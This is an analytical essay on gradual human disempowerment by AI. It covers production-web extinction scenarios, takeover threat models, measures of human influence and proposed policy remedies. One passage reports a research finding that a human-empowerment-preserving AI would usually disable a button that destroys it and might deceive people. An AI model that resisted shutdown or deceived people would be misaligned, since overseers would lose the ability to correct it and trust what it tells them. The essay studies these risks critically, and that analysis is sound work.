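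Automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then begin to supply one another with everything they need. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a "production web", and it can keep growing without human workers or customers. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, they depend on them for their basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle, and the climate deteriorates.

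Some of these dangers are much nearer than others. The atmosphere holds enough oxygen for about 30,000 years of burning fuel at today's rate, so land and water would run short long before oxygen did. Heat could become a problem sooner. The energy people use ends up as heat, which currently adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases and other human influences add nearly 3 watts. If energy use grew by 18% a year and came from nuclear power, its heat would match those other influences after about 26 years. After another 14 years it would be ten times as large, enough to warm the planet by roughly 20°C.

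Critch told three versions of this story in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one, managers lose their jobs first. In another, engineers do, and in the third, banks automate to keep up. All three end in extinction because competition rewards whoever automates next. He compared this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. In the same way, making one company's AI safer might have little effect on where the economy ends up.

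A reader of the 2021 post asked where a company with aligned AI would use its resources against its own shareholders' interests. The question is a serious problem for anyone using the story to show that obedient AI could lead to extinction. In Critch and Russell's version, the companies' goals are opaque because the software learned them by imitating human business leaders, and they turn out not to include keeping people alive. The story is therefore partly about misaligned AI. Shareholders with obedient AI might still pollute for profit, as companies do now, but they would need breathable air and a tolerable climate themselves.

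### Critch's estimate

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch put the chance that humanity would gradually hand over control to AI and die out as a result at 50%. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. He gave a separate 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence systems, for a total of 85%. His figures imply that if humanity survived those first systems, it would still have a 77% (50/65) chance of dying out.

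This estimate is one researcher's judgement, and he did not derive it from a model or data. It is far higher than the 5% median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Critch's main reason is that some people would accept human extinction. He uses "successionism" for the view that it is acceptable for machines to replace humanity, whether people hold it because they are selfish, dislike humanity or see AI as humanity's children. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guesses that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. He expects automation to make such people more powerful until they die out too.

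One commenter replied that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power, so a small minority could outweigh them only if not caring whether people survive gave it a very large competitive advantage. Another commenter thought that technology capable of running an economy without people would probably kill everyone faster in some other way. Critch agreed with this for extinction within ten years, but his estimate covers deaths up to 2050.

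### Comfortable powerlessness

A permanently diminished future is easier to reach than extinction because people only have to lose their influence for good, and nobody has to die. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". They might still live very well, despite the misery the comparison suggests. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people received 0.1% of it, they would be as rich as they are now, but something other than people would decide how to use the remaining 99.9%.

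Gradual Disempowerment compares a milder version of this outcome to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors did, but their cultures have little influence within the states around them. But Indigenous peoples have regained some of what they lost. In 2020, the US Supreme Court ruled that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation for the purposes of criminal law. The Creek Nation could press its claim because it still had treaties and access to courts and lawyers.

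Whether comfortable powerlessness counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability. If people could still take back control but had only a 1% chance of ever doing so, they would have nearly all of their potential but would have lost most of the expected value of their future.

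Growth might also benefit nobody. In a 2014 book, Bostrom imagined machines that replace people but have no conscious experience, leaving a rich world with no one to enjoy it. He called this a "Disneyland with no children". If the machines were conscious and enjoyed their lives, the growth would benefit them, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine.

People's values could also change until they no longer minded losing influence. Ord distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, those that a few people force on everyone else, and those that most people living in them want. Gradual disempowerment could start as one that nobody wants, with each firm and government following its own incentives, and become one that people want as AI-made culture changed their tastes. Bostrom similarly imagines a genie that grants humanity one wish for its future, and argues that people could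 choose badly even if they all agreed on the wish.

People's contentment would therefore be weak evidence that things had gone well. But values have always changed, and some changes, such as the rejection of slavery, were great improvements. A change in values is more trustworthy when people can hear the arguments against it and go back if persuaded.

### Handing over control on purpose

Some people would welcome a handover to AI that was wiser than they were. People already trust surgeons and pilots with their lives. Human governments have started terrible wars, and AI that cared about people and had better judgement might run the world better. Insisting on permanent human control could preserve human mistakes. Bostrom lends this view some support. He thinks permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe, and he hopes for a future with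 much greater intelligence and sounder judgement.

The best reply is that nobody in the gradual disempowerment scenario makes a deliberate, reversible decision to hand over humanity's control. An elderly man who gives his daughter power of attorney does so because he trusts her, and he can cancel it while he is still of sound mind. In the scenario, a hospital automates to save money and a ministry automates to keep up with its rivals, and together such choices hand over control that no one meant to give away. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts that a planned handover could turn out well but says a good outcome is especially unlikely if people lose control by accident.

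Being able to reverse a handover has a cost, because people might take back control from AI that was doing a good job. Suppose that a future under wise AI is worth 100, a future under flawed AI is worth 0, and a future under human control is worth 50. Suppose also that keeping the power to reverse lowers the value of wise AI to 95, because people sometimes interfere, but lets them escape flawed AI. If p is the chance that the AI is wise, a permanent handover is worth 100p and a reversible one is worth:

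95p + 50(1 − p)

The permanent handover is better only if p is above about 91%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the case for a permanent handover requires great confidence in the AI, while the case for a reversible one depends on people being able to recognise flawed AI.

### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions, even important ones, doesn't make disempowerment permanent. People may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the AI they use, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when none of these gives them a realistic way to regain influence.

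Dependence on AI could prevent people from regaining influence, even without any use of force. Critch and Russell compare it to ants that feed on acacia trees and eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, so they have to protect the trees to survive. A country that had forgotten how to run its power grid without AI would find it very hard to switch the AI off. Surveillance and automated weapons could stop people who tried, and people's values could change so that they no longer wanted to.

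Bostrom argues that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would never happen, and that a stagnant or repeating pattern is less likely to persist over longer periods. If people had a 10% chance of regaining control in each decade, their chance of regaining it would be 65% within a century and over 99% within five centuries.

If the chance of regaining control instead starts at 10% per decade and halves every decade, people have only about a 19% chance of ever regaining it. Harsh regimes have usually ended because a ruler died, heirs quarrelled, soldiers changed sides or a neighbour invaded. AI doesn't age, and its operators can copy it, so an automated regime would avoid some of these weaknesses, though it could still make mistakes or face rivals.

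Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment would be permanent, but they focus on why people would lose influence and say much less about why people could never regain it. This is one of the largest gaps between their six claims and their conclusion.

### Whether slow change leaves time

A slow process should give people longer to notice and respond. A commenter on Critch's post argued that if advanced AI existed for years before extinction, people could use it to agree on where they were heading and which policies would help. The response to ozone-depleting chemicals is an encouraging precedent. Scientists warned about them in 1974, governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and the ozone layer is now recovering. But responding to AI may be harder, because manufacturers could sell substitutes for those chemicals, and the chemicals had no influence over the governments that restricted them.

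There may be less time to act than the word "gradual" suggests. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* distinguishes the point when people can no longer save themselves from the later point when they die. It quotes an AI researcher's guess, from early 2025, that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty. On those figures, the world could still look survivable for five years or more after people had lost the ability to save themselves. The figures are guesses, but the distinction is sound, because the last chance to act can pass long before anyone is visibly harmed.

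Waiting also means people must give up more to act. Early in Critch and Russell's story, people could limit the automated companies by accepting slower growth. By the end, even a successful shutdown brings decades of hardship and possibly famine, because the companies supply nearly everything. The evidence of harm is clearest when stopping would cause the most hardship, and people who disagree about the evidence will also disagree about when to stop.

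## The research and policies the authors proposed

Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring human influence so that people can tell when they are losing it and act before the harm is obvious. They also proposed limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and learning how to align whole systems of people and AI, which they called "ecosystem alignment". They offered these as directions for research and policy, and wrote that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

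### What an index of human influence would count

In August 2025, Duvenaud told Wiblin that Deger Turan, a co-author of the paper who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud expected the work to be very hard, because they would have to define what a group of people wants and work out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

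The paper suggests indicators for each system. For the economy, these include AI's share of GDP and the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI. For culture, researchers could track how much of what people read and watch is still made by humans. For the state, they could track the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

National accounts divide income between labour and capital, and income from AI counts as capital income. To calculate AI's share, statisticians would need firms to report separately what they pay for AI and what they earn from it. The result could greatly understate AI's influence, because GDP depends on prices. Suppose an insurer replaces ten assessors, who together cost $500,000 a year, with AI that costs $20,000 a year. AI now does all their work, but the insurer spends only 4% of the old wage bill on it. Electricity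 sales are only about 2% of US GDP, though very little of the economy would run without electricity. A chip shortage could instead raise AI's price and its share of GDP without increasing its influence.

To measure how much content is human-made, researchers would need a sample of what people see, weighted by the time they spend on it, and a reliable record of how each item was made. Even then, authorship is a poor guide to human influence. If a Kurdish journalist uses AI to translate her article into English, she reaches more readers, but the translation counts as AI-made. Videos count as fully human-made if their creator writes every word himself, even if he chooses subjects that a recommendation algorithm will promote.

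A law's length, exceptions and references to other laws are easy to count, but they can mislead as measures of how hard it is to understand. A law that lets a minister set benefits "by any suitable automated method" is short and clear, but it leaves all the complicated rules to software. A long tax law full of worked examples may be easier to follow. A better test would give citizens and judges a practical question and see whether they can answer it from the law without AI.

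To find out which decisions AI mainly makes, researchers would need company records showing who drafted each decision, which alternatives people considered, how long they spent and what they changed. Simply counting the decisions would still be misleading, because a retailer makes thousands of restocking decisions for every decision to close a shop.

### A firm where people approve everything

Kulveit and colleagues also asked how to distinguish AI that assists people from AI that displaces their influence. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 decisions a month that together commit $10 million. AI drafts 900 of them, which commit $3 million, and people draft the other 100. People approve all 1,000.

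| Measure | Result | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that people approve | 100% | People are in charge |
| Decisions that people draft | 10% | AI is in charge |
| Spending on decisions that people draft | 70% | People make the big choices |

All three figures are correct, but none shows whether people could get a different result if they wanted one. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence, so the approval rate would be 100% whether or not they still had that influence.

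The firm can't learn much from the rejection rate, because reviewers who reject nothing may be careless or may be reading excellent drafts. It could find out which by planting 50 flawed drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only five, they are mostly just signing the drafts. The firm should also track how much time reviewers have for each draft, because that time can fall while the approval rate stays at 100%. Reviewers with 150 hours a month can spend ten minutes on each of 900 drafts, but only one minute on each if the AI starts producing 9,000.

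Planted errors only test whether reviewers notice drafts that fail the firm's existing aims. To test whether people can still steer, managers could change an aim, for example by deciding to favour local suppliers even if they cost 5% more. The AI is assisting them if the next month's orders change accordingly, but has displaced some of their influence if the orders stay the same. The result is hardest to interpret when the AI talks the managers out of the idea. It may have given them good advice or picked the figures that would discourage them, and the firm's records could look the same in both cases.

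The test also measures only the managers' influence. A warehouse worker who can no longer threaten to strike has lost influence even if the managers have kept all of theirs.

Governments and firms could also game any single indicator. If a law required people to draft half of all decisions, staff could paste in text from a chatbot. Raymond Douglas (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, therefore called for varied indicators that allow for important things nobody can measure well. He also warned that governments may have reasons to reduce human influence, which is a good reason for someone else to collect the figures.

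Much of the existing data measures how much AI there is rather than how much control people have. Gondauri and Batiashvili argue that no single indicator can capture AI's economic role, and list separate figures for investment, adoption by firms, robots, electricity use and jobs. A website called *Tracking AI Influence* gathers similar figures with gradual disempowerment in mind. A rise in such figures would not necessarily mean that people had lost control, since the firm in the example could double its use of AI without its managers losing any.

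### Tipping points and remedies

The paper also proposes research into where the tipping points lie, beyond which human influence is critically weak. Ecologists also try to detect tipping points in lakes and fisheries before they are crossed, and one warning sign they look for is slower recovery from small shocks.

The earlier illustration of links between the economy and the state behaves this way. When the links have a strength of 0.05, half the harm from a shock is gone after about 14 periods, but at 0.09, just short of the tipping point, this takes about 69. Researchers could track how long courts and ministries take to reverse unlawful automated decisions. Longer delays would be a warning, though they might only show that the courts were short of money.

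Dependence is easier to test directly. A hospital could run for a day without its AI, just as some organisations already practise for power cuts. If staff managed well one year and badly the next, the hospital would know it was losing the ability to go back to working without AI.

Governments could test local remedies using the method from the tax experiment in Kananga. They could require careful human review in half of their benefit offices, chosen at random, and compare how many mistakes claimants got corrected in each half. But such an experiment would miss the effect of competition between countries, which Kulveit and his co-authors expect to undermine many remedies.

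In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) took up all three questions for military AI but made little progress on answering them. They concluded that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. Once they have one, long-term studies and forecasting methods might detect it early.

In September 1983, Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the warning on, but judged it a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alert. Fujimoto and Benz use this example to ask whether military AI could allow this kind of disobedience. Armed forces could test this in exercises by checking how often officers reject a false warning and whether their rejection stops a counterattack.

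### Limits on AI

Kulveit and colleagues proposed requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI may do alone in some fields, and restricting its ownership of assets. Institutions have a reason to serve people because they depend on them, and rules like these would preserve some of that dependence.

The paper's own argument about competition counts against legal limits on AI. If the law requires a person to approve every loan, a bank can hire someone to approve whatever the AI recommends, and the more the rule costs, the more reason the bank has to do this. A country that enforces the rule strictly may also grow more slowly than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues accept both points and call such limits stopgaps. Douglas thinks red tape is "basically doomed in the long term" but crucial in the short term.

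A ban on AI owning property should cost firms much less than some other limits. Competition gives owners no reason to let AI keep the money it makes, as Davidson noted in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, so firms should lose little from the ban and have little reason to evade it. It would also block one of the main ways everyone, including the rich, could lose economic power. But it wouldn't help owners who no longer understood what their AI was doing.

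Limits agreed between countries need inspection. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from a missile's warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement shows whether people control a weapon. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armed forces use, which is easier to verify but provides little information about who gives the orders.

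They also suggest that each country might be safer if it insisted that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, even people it distrusts, because fully autonomous weapons could be worse. If so, rivals would have a shared reason to accept a limit that neither would adopt alone.

### A tax on tokens

Kulveit and his co-authors also proposed taxing AI revenue, both to support people and to subsidise human work in important fields. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) worked out one version in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Under a 10% token tax, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer lives. A country like Argentina would therefore receive revenue even if all the AI companies and data centres were abroad.

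A company could underreport its tokens, so the cloud provider that runs its models would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, the provider would charge a standard amount based on average use, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the system. Irwin and his co-authors concede that the first two methods still pose unsolved problems, so for now auditors would have to use the third, which is the most intrusive. Firms that run open models on their own computers could avoid the tax unless governments tracked advanced chips.

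The tax is also weak as a remedy for disempowerment because it covers only final consumption. It exempts services that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. A student would pay tax on a chatbot, but an insurer that replaced its assessors with AI apparently wouldn't, so the tax would raise money without removing the insurer's reason to replace them.

The revenue could also shrink as AI gets cheaper. The paper argues for taxing tokens rather than computation because a model that becomes more efficient still produces the same number of tokens. But the tax is a percentage of the bill, so if the price of a thousand tokens halves, the tax on them halves too. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, though governments would need different rates for different models and languages because the same sentence can take more tokens in some than in others.

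American opposition could also be a problem. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and they suggest that countries act in groups.

Even a tax that worked perfectly would correct the economy by making the state more powerful and people more dependent on it, which is the burden shifting that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, but a later government could still keep the tax and spend the money on something else.

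### Helping people keep up

Besides limits to hold AI back, Kulveit and colleagues proposed strengthening human influence to help people keep up with AI. They suggested faster and more representative democratic processes, laws and AI output that people can understand, better forecasting, and AI delegates that represent people's interests.

Faster democracy could backfire if the paper is right about culture. If citizens voted on laws by phone every week, laws would follow public opinion more closely, including opinions that AI had just changed. Most of the AI's effect in the persuasion experiments wore off within months, so a vote the next day would reflect far more of it than a vote the next year, unless people kept hearing the same message. Weekly voting would remove some of the protection that delay gives.

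AI delegates could make agreements that people are too slow or too busy to negotiate. In the earlier example of ten fishing companies, nine companies' delegates could each offer the tenth 0.2 to leave its extra boat in port. The tenth would get 1.8 instead of a net 1.5, and each of the others would avoid a loss of 0.5. Douglas thinks bargaining like this, if it were free and perfect, would greatly reduce many dangers from AI, though not all.

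The delegates would have to be faithful, so this remedy depends on developers having largely solved the alignment of individual systems. It also depends on people still having some leverage for their delegates to use. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud doubted that governments would allow citizens to have AI capable of organising effective protest. He expected the state to keep the most capable systems for itself.

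Douglas also wants developers to build AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them. He suggests tests that score how well a person and an AI work together, which would give companies a score to improve. Ryan Greenblatt replied that full automation would soon follow anyway, so the benefit would be brief. Douglas agreed that it probably would, but thought even a short extension of the period when people still contribute would be valuable, because people with AI could do especially useful work during it.

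### An AI that tries to preserve human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, tried to make human influence something an AI could calculate and protect. Their AI doesn't need to know what people want. It estimates how likely each person is to achieve each of many possible goals, and counts distant achievements for less. With the setting they recommend, a person's power in bits is:

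I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

C₁ is the person's chance of achieving the first goal, C₂ the second, and so on. Someone who can reliably choose between two outcomes has 1 bit of power, and someone who can reliably choose between four has 2 bits. But someone with a 50% chance of achieving each of four outcomes has 0 bits, because squaring the chances gives uncertain outcomes less weight than reliable ones.

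The AI then combines everyone's power, giving extra weight to those who have least. A number called ξ sets how much extra. Suppose everybody has 1 bit of power and ξ is 2. The AI would have to give at least four other people unlimited power to make up for taking away one person's only choice. The value of ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last choice against gains to the rest of humanity.

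Heitzig and Potham worked out how such an AI would behave in simple models. It would ask people to confirm orders they might have given by mistake, and would avoid overwhelming them with options. It would usually let people pause it, but it would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people who relied on its help would lose that help for good.

This last result is a serious problem for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. The more people depend on the AI, the more power they would lose without it, and so the stronger its reason to stop them from getting rid of it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it might break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason to reduce their dependence on it. They also expect that the AI might deceive people about one another if the false beliefs helped those people achieve more.

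Their work makes a vague aim precise enough for others to find its faults. It is far from a usable system, because the models involve only a few people and the AI needs an accurate picture of how people behave. A company would also have to choose this objective over higher profits, so competition would discourage its adoption, as it does with limits on AI.

### Aligning whole systems

Ecosystem alignment is meant to give the other proposals a clearer goal. A government can't decide how much human oversight to require, or what its delegates should bargain for, without some idea of a good future in which AI is far more capable than people. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that no one yet has a compelling picture of such a future. They wanted researchers to study people, institutions and AI as one system, drawing on fields such as ecology and institutional economics.

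Douglas explains that giving individuals more power wouldn't be enough, because the institutions that citizens shape also shape what citizens want. A healthy democracy needs a constitution and courts, as well as citizens who want to keep them. He hopes for a "friendly Leviathan", a state that is neither too strong nor absent, and for a branch of game theory that treats both groups and their members as agents. One test of the theory would be whether it could explain why the US Constitution has not led to complete centralisation of power.

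Researchers have started to build tools that might help, including simulations of small societies with hundreds of AI agents. Duvenaud is working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, on models trained only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. Researchers could use such a model to predict the headlines of 1940, improve the method until the predictions were good, and then apply it to a current model to forecast the 2030s. A method that works for 1940 might still fail for a world without human labour, because such a world has no historical precedent.

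Ecosystem alignment is the least developed of the four groups, and nobody can yet say what a solution would look like. Douglas's best guess is that people will have to wait for early, aligned AGI to solve it.

### Whether the work can wait

Davidson argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that much of this work should wait. Preparing for a coup or an AI takeover is urgent because it may be too late to respond once either is visible. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, would give people time to see what was going wrong and use powerful AI to fix it. If everyone was losing power, they would also all have a strong reason to help. Acting now could also do harm, since he thinks it would be a mistake to keep AI out of human roles once there is strong evidence that it is aligned.

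Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could lose the means to correct the problem as it develops. Voters, courts and a free press would have to carry out any remedy, but they may be weaker by the time the problem is obvious. Duvenaud made the same point to Wiblin, saying that forecasting, government and coordination need to become much better before people lose their practical power.

Suppose researchers working now have a 10% chance of finding a remedy, and researchers with better AI will have a 60% chance in ten years. If people had to choose one, waiting would be better as long as the chance that they could still apply a remedy by then was above about 17%. But they can do both. If the chance that they can still apply a later remedy is 50%, waiting alone has a 30% chance of success, and working now as well raises this to 37%.

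Davidson's argument for waiting is most convincing for the theory of ecosystem alignment, where progress is slow and AI might help enormously. It is less convincing for a ban on AI ownership, which would be easier to pass before AI systems own anything and before anyone profits from their ownership. It is weakest for measurement, because researchers can't go back and collect a baseline. For example, a firm that starts planting errors to test its reviewers in 2036 can't find out how many they would have caught in 2026.
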